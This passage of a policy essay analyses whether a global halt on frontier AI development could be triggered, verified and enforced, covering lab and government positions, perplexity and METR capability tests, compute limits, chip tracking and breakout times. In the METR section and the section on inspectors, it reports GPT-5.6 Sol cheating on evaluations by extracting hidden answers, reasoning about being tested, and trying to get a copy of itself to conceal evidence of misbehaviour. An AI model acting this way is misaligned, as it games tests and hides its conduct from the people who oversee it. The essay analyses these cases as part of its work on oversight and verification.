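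OpenAI's engineers also knew how to solve the problem they had in September, by looking for holes in the software, patching them and testing again. Patching would not be enough if a halt could end only once somebody had shown how to control a far more capable model. The September pause does show that a company can restart quickly while it still has its staff and chips.

### Who wants limits, and on what terms

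The heads of the leading laboratories came to support slowing down during 2026. On 4 June Anthropic published a report favouring a coordinated slowdown or pause, provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries joined and could verify one another's compliance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a cool reception. Two days before the report, OpenAI had argued that elected governments should decide the pace, and Altman had previously dismissed Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing".

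By 11 September Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with his staff. Within days he, Amodei and Elon Musk had said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that pacing would be "well worth this cost", though he added that it did not mean stopping. Anthropic was more guarded in its October filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would let outside evaluators work on its premises whatever its rivals did, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay goes a little further than the filing.

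In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Their request leaves open whether anyone should use these tools to slow down, so signing it does not imply support for a halt. Amodei, for example, signed it although he opposes a pause.

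Support for an actual halt comes mainly from outside the industry. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Like anti-whaling campaigners, they would lose no revenue from a halt.

The most powerful opponent of a halt is the White House. The Trump administration has long favoured light regulation, partly because it wants to stay ahead of China. In early June 2026 it issued an executive order that acknowledged the security risks of frontier models but relied on voluntary partnerships with developers rather than requiring approval before release. Chip makers also have reason to oppose a halt, since training runs use enormous numbers of their chips. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts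 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for supporting controls on chip exports to China. A long halt would threaten sales everywhere, not just in China.

Outside shareholders couldn't vote down a decision by Anthropic to observe a halt. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic must also, by law, weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' profits. Outside shareholders could sell their shares, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, so it could survive without new money for some time. A developer with less cash or more impatient owners would be under far more pressure to resume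 training.

The economist Alex Tabarrok says the public is largely wary of the AI industry. A halt would also take away little that voters could see. But public support can fade, and Americans had come to favour resuming nuclear tests even before the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. People may be even more wary of a foreign country with better AI than they are of AI companies.

### Do the leading companies want protection from rivals?

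Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. He later argued that the company wanted to suppress cheaper open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic hoped to freeze the market while it was ahead.

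The timing of Anthropic's June report encouraged such suspicions. The company had confidentially filed a draft prospectus three days earlier, a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A warning that its models might soon improve themselves was also an advertisement for them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but notes that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf argues that outside monitors will have little effect unless a government can impose serious penalties, as it can on banks.

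Amodei's September plan included waivers from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian laboratory Cohere, warned that this would let a handful of powerful laboratories in one country decide how fast everybody's technology could advance. He has a commercial interest, but his objection holds regardless, because companies that agree on a limit for safety's sake can also use it to avoid competing.

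In Anthropic's defence, Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture happens over years and mostly out of sight, whereas AI rules are being debated in public. Amodei's November proposals would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he says that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. thezvi, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on both.

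Anthropic's lobbying complicates this defence. A draft bill that it had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. One of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. So either the company changed its mind under pressure, or its lobbyists had been asking for something its chief executive opposes.

Whether a rule protects the leading developers depends more on its design than on its supporters' motives. If every developer had to pay for the same audits and licences, the cost would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first, while companies behind them could keep training until they reached it. That would shrink the leaders' advantage, although a company already past the limit would keep whatever lead it had when the halt began.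 The accusation of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against industry-wide licensing than against a halt at the frontier.

### Closer to nuclear testing than to whaling

When the whaling ban took effect, the industry had been shrinking for years, and most governments had no whalers who would object. AI companies are growing very fast, and the US president sides with those who want to keep going. In this respect, opponents of an AI halt look more like the weapons laboratories and military chiefs who pressed for nuclear tests throughout the moratorium. They have money and allies in government, and they can argue that stopping would endanger the country.

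The supporters of an AI halt are harder to match to the precedents. The American weapons laboratories never asked for a test moratorium, but the heads of AI laboratories are asking for limits on their own work. They are more like the biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and wanted to resume them. Their support makes a halt easier to begin, but it may not last, because they would press to resume as soon as they thought their safeguards were good enough or suspected a rival of cheating.

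A halt would probably strengthen its opponents at first. A whaling company that stops whaling has little else to sell, so the moratorium left fewer and fewer people with a reason to fight it. But AI companies would still earn income from existing models, and they could use any savings on training to pay lobbyists. Chip makers and the owners of half-built data centres would fight hardest in these early years, when their losses would be largest.

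After several years this could change. Investors would have written off the projects that depended on frontier training, and many researchers would have moved to other work. Auditors and safety staff whose jobs depended on the halt would have a reason to defend it. A company that dominated the market for permitted models might also oppose lifting the halt, even after researchers had found a safe way to resume, because the halt spared it the expense of developing better models.

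## Could the parties verify a trigger and detect a breach?

Rival governments could probably detect a very large forbidden training run, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But they would struggle to agree on when a halt should begin. Measuring what a model can do is much harder than detecting a training run, and no existing test is precise enough to settle a dispute between parties who want different answers.

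### What perplexity measures

Eight days before OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it as a common measure for setting such limits.

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, its score over N tokens is:

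log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. The third column below converts OpenAI's scores into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token. This probability is a geometric mean and assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
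|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary tests partly because those go out of date. The tests used for GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4. Using perplexity also avoids having to guess which abilities to test for. He expects important new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says "we may not be testing for them today". Unlike a compute limit, perplexity also reflects better training methods. A developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before the later training that turns the model into a product.

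OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations because perplexity misses a lot. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI had taught its models to reason at length before answering, which made them far more capable without improving their perplexity. A halt triggered by perplexity alone would have ignored most of that progress. The score also doesn't show which abilities a model has. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in response that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

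### Comparing scores from different laboratories

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, so their scores don't mean the same thing. One remedy is to measure how well a model predicts each byte of text instead of each token:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose one laboratory's model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another's has a loss of 0.90 with tokens that average 5 bytes. The first comes to 0.29 bits per byte and the second to 0.26, so the second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

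The laboratories would still have to agree on which text to test their models on. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. An equally capable model trained on different material might do worse on that sample. Microsoft's score, 0.819, could be compared with OpenAI's because OpenAI let Microsoft use the sample and the two companies split text the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this "a special case".

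Sharing the test text would also let developers manipulate their scores. Developers normally want a good score, but a developer trying to avoid a halt would want a bad one. It could leave text similar to the test out of its training data and appear further from the limit than it was. An outside evaluator could keep the text secret, but would need access to every company's unreleased models.

Small errors could also matter a great deal, because the window in which Pachocki expects new abilities is only 0.02 wide. OpenAI admits that its sample is small. Real text is partly unpredictable, so no model can score 0 on it, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects slight improvements near that minimum to bring large gains in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a first limit or a date.

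### Three estimates for one model

The alternative is to test directly for a dangerous ability, but this can go badly, as it did in June when METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tests include more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

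GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

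Suppose an agreement had said that a halt would begin once a model reached a certain time horizon:

| Threshold | Cheating counts as failure (11.3 hours) | Cheating left out (71 hours) | Cheating counts as success (over 270 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, a working day | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| 40 hours, a working week | No halt | Halt | Halt |
| 160 hours, four working weeks | No halt | No halt | Halt |

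OpenAI and a rival could both have cited METR's figures and reached opposite conclusions about whether a model had crossed either of the higher thresholds. Even an 8-hour threshold could have been disputed, because the confidence interval for the lowest estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours.

Both sides could be arguing in good faith. METR's usual rule makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether a model will do a task properly, but it makes a model that cheats look weaker than one that doesn't. A model that can break into its own test may be more dangerous for that reason. But finding the answer key to a week-long task doesn't prove that the model could have done a week's work.

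METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That was a reasonable judgement, but a government might not accept it if its own companies had to stop as a result. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

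The parties could prevent some disputes by agreeing in advance on the tests, the instructions to the model and the treatment of cheating. They would also need a rule for inconclusive results. Such results would help a developer near the threshold if only a clear result could start the halt, but if they could start it too, they would help a rival that wanted to stop the leader from advancing.

Better-behaved models could make testing harder still. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being tested. If a later model cheated less, METR says, it might have become more honest or learned to avoid detection. To tell which, evaluators would need much deeper access to a company's systems than they usually get before a release.

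### Why the MIRI draft limits compute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods, have drafted a treaty that avoids capability tests as its main limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that they would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a capability test could come too late. Their limits are strict:

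- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. This is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Models that existed before the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.
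- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

A compute limit has to fall as training methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators lower the limit when capability tests show that a model matches earlier models with less compute. A capability-triggered halt could similarly use a test to determine when it begins and a compute limit to define what it forbids. The parties would then argue about capabilities mainly at the start and whenever someone wanted to change the limit.

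Those later arguments could still weaken the halt. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block the lasting reductions needed to keep up with better training methods.

### Finding the chips

Governments could start with the companies that make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 paper by Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, proposes that the leading producers hand over their production and sales records. Auditors would compare the number of chips sold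 with the number each country had declared, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for missing chips.

Sales records would miss smuggled chips and any from factories that the auditors didn't monitor. China is building its own supply chain, so its cooperation would matter more each year. Chips sold before the agreement could also be hard to trace, because they may have changed hands several times. The MIRI draft would give countries 120 days to find and declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners would then have to keep these clusters at sites open to inspection.

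How small a cluster matters depends on how long it would take to complete a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second when training, so n chips need roughly this long for a run of C FLOP:

time in seconds = C / (n × 10¹⁵)

The table applies this to the draft's limit and to a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model with a trillion parameters. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard the cluster would be to find.

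| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 11 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3½ months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 29 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 180 years | No declaration required |

With current methods, anyone training a very large model quickly would need a data centre that intelligence agencies could probably find. But someone could exceed the MIRI limit by a little in a few months with 100 chips, which might escape notice.

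### Watching what the chips do

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors could first check the speed of the cables between the chips. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and heat, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the owner's declared jobs to check that they produced the same results.

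Nobody knows how well these checks would work against a government determined to defeat them. Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that such a government might fake a chip's workload, extract its secret keys or use lasers to alter the data inside it. Secure monitoring devices built into the chips would help, but they don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing them would take two to five years, and knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose chips designed not to exceed a set amount of computation, also concede that such hardware isn't ready. Until it is, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors with physical access. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

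The draft allows foreign inspectors less access to military and intelligence sites, since governments might otherwise refuse to join. This would leave an obvious gap, because a government that wanted to train a secret model would probably choose such a site.

### Inspectors inside laboratories

Choussat and Khoja think governments could avoid most of these technical problems by watching people as well as chips. The United States and China would each send inspectors into the other's frontier laboratories. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. Much of this information already exists because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

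This would let governments enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision. Inspectors could also check what a company was training an existing model to do. They might, for example, allow training that made the model harder to misuse but forbid training that made it better at designing its successors.

The idea needs no new technology, but no government has tried it on a rival's AI companies. Choussat and Khoja compare it to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But counting warheads is easier than judging whether research is forbidden, and it doesn't teach the inspector how to build a better warhead. The proposal would therefore run into the trade-off between transparency and security that has prevented many other agreements. Choussat and Khoja reply that both countries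 can already steal most of these secrets. That may be true of companies as they are now, but stealing secrets is slower and yields less than being allowed to read everything.

Inspectors would also struggle with the volume of records. They could use AI agents, including the company's own, to search for violations. But OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Inspectors would need to check much of the work themselves or bring agents they had reason to trust.

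Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. Under the MIRI draft, a government must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the agreement's Executive Council orders a visit. But the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to every visit. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, as the Soviet Union wanted to do in the test-ban talks. The draft also caps visits at 20 a year for each country, the same number the Americans asked for in 1960.

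### What staff could report

Employees might report breaches that inspectors missed. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, and would offer the employees and their families asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues think people working on a secret project might be especially willing to report it because they would understand the danger.

There are few enough AI researchers that governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential to frontier work. It would be a warning sign if several well-known researchers suddenly left their jobs and stopped publishing.

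Nobody can predict whether or when a report will arrive, though. A secret project could recruit people who believed in it, and employees in an authoritarian state would risk far more than their jobs. Reports are useful as a deterrent and as grounds for an inspection, but a lack of reports would not prove that a rival was complying.

### What the checks would miss

Algorithmic progress would gradually undermine a compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a model that once took C FLOP would need only:

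C / 3^t

At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in two years and about 10²⁴ in a little over four. A developer could then train it without exceeding the MIRI limit. A dangerous run that needed 10,000 chips at the start would need about 1,100 two years later, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that governments could find a cluster that small. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

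The MIRI draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. This ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers can do such research. Inspectors might notice an unfamiliar method in a run that needed their approval, but they wouldn't see it there if its inventors saved it for a secret project or for use after the halt.

Further training of released models would be almost as hard to police. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft lets people keep without declaring, could exceed the limit on further training in 73 days. This could be a serious loophole, since much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining.

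Some dangerous work might not involve training. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much just by running. That assumption is weaker now, as Pachocki says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. If a halt left such models running, inspectors would need to know what people were asking them to do, which is harder to check than whether a large training run is under way.

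### How long a breach might go unnoticed

Scher and colleagues think governments could locate a large undeclared data centre in days or weeks. Under their draft, the accused country would then have five days to explain itself and, if the council ordered an inspection, another 24 hours to let inspectors in. They don't estimate the total delay, but these figures suggest that the other parties might confirm a breach one to six weeks after it began if nobody obstructed the process. A hidden centre with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 11 days, so the model might be ready before the inspectors arrived. Building the centre would take much longer, however, which would give satellites more time to spot it.

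There is no good basis for a similar estimate about a 1,000-chip cluster or secret research, either of which could go unnoticed for years.

The seismographs of 1958 had a similar weakness, since they could reliably identify only large underground explosions. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easier to detect than small clusters, just as tests in the atmosphere were easier to detect than small underground explosions. A developer could also hide a training run by splitting it among many small sites, much as a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a cavity, though training across distant sites is difficult.

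AI inspectors might catch a large training run before it finished, because it can last for months, whereas a nuclear explosion is over in an instant. But a five-kiloton bomb shook the ground as much in 1961 as in 1958, while better training methods would make a dangerous run smaller and harder to detect every year. Preparations would also be harder to spot. American intelligence missed months of Soviet test preparations in 1961, and a company would need much less time to switch a data centre full of chips from running permitted models to training, so inspectors would have to be there already.

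Scher and colleagues mention the 1963 treaty, which exempted underground tests, as a precedent for an agreement that starts with the easiest targets. Countries might declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30, though the delay would give them more time to hide smaller ones. If governments stopped there, they could verify most of what they had banned. But developers would have a strong incentive to shift to smaller runs and better methods, just as the superpowers moved their tests underground.

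## What would a country or company gain by breaking the halt?

A developer that broke a halt would gain whatever progress it could make before its rivals noticed and started training again. A few weeks of progress would matter little to a developer that began months behind, more to the leader, and far more to any developer whose AI systems could speed up further AI development.

### Leaders and followers

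Measured by model release dates, American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk would add two months to that gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

China would probably be further behind if its companies couldn't learn from American models. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though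 it expects distillers to find ways around them. A Chinese company that broke a halt could still learn from the last American models, but once it had caught up it would have no better model to learn from.

Common estimates put the best open models six to eight months behind the best closed ones. No agreement can recall the copies people have downloaded, so even a newcomer could start from one. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that this lag is too short to count as a safety strategy, whether it is three months or eighteen.

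A simple sum shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that everyone who is training advances at the same speed and everyone who observes the halt stands still. Then, in months of progress:

final lead = starting lead + detection lag + time rivals need to restart

The table assumes that rivals take a month to restart. Six weeks is the last section's upper estimate for confirming a large undeclared data centre.

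| Who breaks the halt | Starting lead | Final lead if caught after six weeks | Final lead if caught after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American leader | 7 months | 9.5 months | 20 months |
| Chinese developer | −7 months | −4.5 months | 6 months |

If the others catch the breach quickly, the Chinese developer ends up less far behind but provokes the Americans into racing again. That is not worth it unless the developer thinks the halt was harming it anyway. It would be better placed under a halt that let developers that were behind train up to a common limit. Once it had reached that limit, the same six-week breach would put it two and a half months ahead.

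For a company, the gain is mainly commercial. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. But openly selling a forbidden model would reveal the breach, so the company would have to use it in secret, perhaps for research, until the halt ended. One open breach could quickly lead to others, though. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

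Governments worry more about security. After meeting Chinese leaders in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, security researcher Muhammad Amir doubts that Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead, or that Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't verify. His first doubt is consistent with the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in 1961 and Japan's renunciation of the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934.

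### Would AI research speed itself up?

This assumes that developers advance at a steady pace. If AI systems did more and more of the research that improves them, a small head start could grow even after rivals resumed training.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient ways to train models, and more efficient training produces better AI. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model it would if:

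a × b × c > 1

- a is the return to research, or how fast training efficiency grows compared with research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- b is how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
- c is how strongly the index responds to better efficiency. They put it at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

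Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (b above 1/6.5, or about 0.15).

Nobody has measured b directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gives:

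ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

This is well short of the threshold. To reach 0.15, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments also need chips. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may be adding more per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, the models released in 2025 did better half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time.

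Several things could stop the acceleration. New methods may work only with more computing power, easy improvements may run out, and AI may get better at narrow technical problems without gaining the judgement to find big new ideas. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper say in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for such bottlenecks is overwhelming and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Fist and colleagues also find evidence that full automation of AI research is approaching, but are less sure how much it would speed up progress.

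This matters for a halt because a secret project is close to the case Cunningham and colleagues describe. It couldn't easily recruit researchers or buy chips without attracting attention, so its people and computing power would stay roughly fixed. Its progress would slow if a × b × c is below 1, but if the product is above 1, the project could keep accelerating on the chips it already had. Its lead might then be permanent by the time anyone found it. A halt triggered by automated research would begin just as this danger became serious.

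### How long a breakout would take

The breakout time has three parts:

breakout time = b + C/(n × r) + u

Here b is the time it takes to prepare a site, C is the number of operations in the training run, n is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and u is the time it takes to turn the trained model into an advantage.

Take the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft treaty, and suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is slower than the 10¹⁵ that Scher and colleagues assume, so the training times below are two and a half times as long as theirs. With 1,000 chips, the middle term is:

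10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

To get ahead, however, a country or company would probably have to go far beyond the limit. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. At the same speed per chip, that comes to roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. The true figure may be higher, since Astra's chips were probably faster.

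| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |

Preparing a site could take no time if its chips were already running permitted models. Finke reports that the fastest a frontier data centre has been built is about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. A government might be able to use the new model for cyberattacks within weeks, but new weapons would take years to design and build. Suppose further training, testing and first use take three months.

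A country or company that broke the halt with 100,000 chips already in place would need about eight months to produce another Astra and put it to use. One that had to build the site first would need 12 to 20 months. Confirming a breach at a large site might take one to six weeks, so the other parties would have months to respond. They would have less time if the violator continued training its best existing model, which could take far less computing power than starting again.

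A run that just passes the limit would be harder to catch. With 10,000 chips, it would be over before inspectors arrived, and a 1,000-chip cluster might escape notice for years. But the developer would get a model trained with only about 1/500 of the computing power that Astra took, which is hardly worth the risk of breaking the agreement with today's methods.

It becomes worthwhile as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, the time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can match Astra is:

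t = ln 500 / ln k

At the commonly used estimate of 3 for k, t is nearly six years, while at 10, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, it is less than three. These estimates come from a period when companies were spending heavily on research, so k should be lower during a halt that also restricted research. Even so, a limit that is safe when a ten-year halt begins could become dangerous well before it ends. By then, 1,000 hidden chips might do in a month what took OpenAI half a year in a vast data centre.

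### Making a breakout slower

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar problem. It limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that Iran would need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. This was meant to give other governments time to notice and react. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

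Some supporters of a pause want to limit AI in the same way. They would set the limit far enough below the level of ability they consider dangerous that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to close the gap. They want a margin this wide because nobody can forecast AI progress very accurately. If a planned three years turned out to be one, governments could still respond, but they might not have time if a planned one year turned out to be four months.

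The parties could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted level of ability or by reducing the number of chips anyone may hold. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the parties would have to tighten one of these limits. That might mean deleting models that companies were already selling.

A two-year margin would be especially hard to maintain under a capability trigger, because a rival that stole or copied the model that set off the halt would have little further to go. To restore the margin, the parties would have to destroy the leader's best models and perhaps several others. The leader would then lose the income that makes a halt bearable, and open models that people had already downloaded would survive. Uranium inspectors could at least weigh the stock and count the centrifuges, but the parties to an AI halt would have to agree on how far each model was from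 being dangerous, which is even harder than agreeing on what it can do now.

Another way to slow a breakout is to change the chips. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would last about ten years and need both the United States and China to take part. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models, as when a chatbot answers a question.

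Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Designers could also make them run only models that had passed safety tests, or build an approved model's weights into the chip itself. Chips with built-in weights exist but don't sell well because new models soon make them obsolete, a drawback that a long pause would remove. Governments would phase out older chips as production of the new ones grew. Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that scientists could keep some training chips in internationally governed "preserves".

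The plan would make a breach far slower, because a country with no training chips would have to make them first. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that copying the supply chain for advanced chips would probably take over a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. China has already made some progress. Amir notes that SMIC, a Chinese chip maker, was producing fairly advanced chips for Huawei phones within a year of the United States tightening its export controls.

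The protection would also be weakest at the start, when many training chips would still exist. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for checking those chips will take time to become reliable. Later, inspectors would have to watch the chip factories, since a factory that makes advanced inference chips could probably switch to training chips much faster than anyone could build a new factory.

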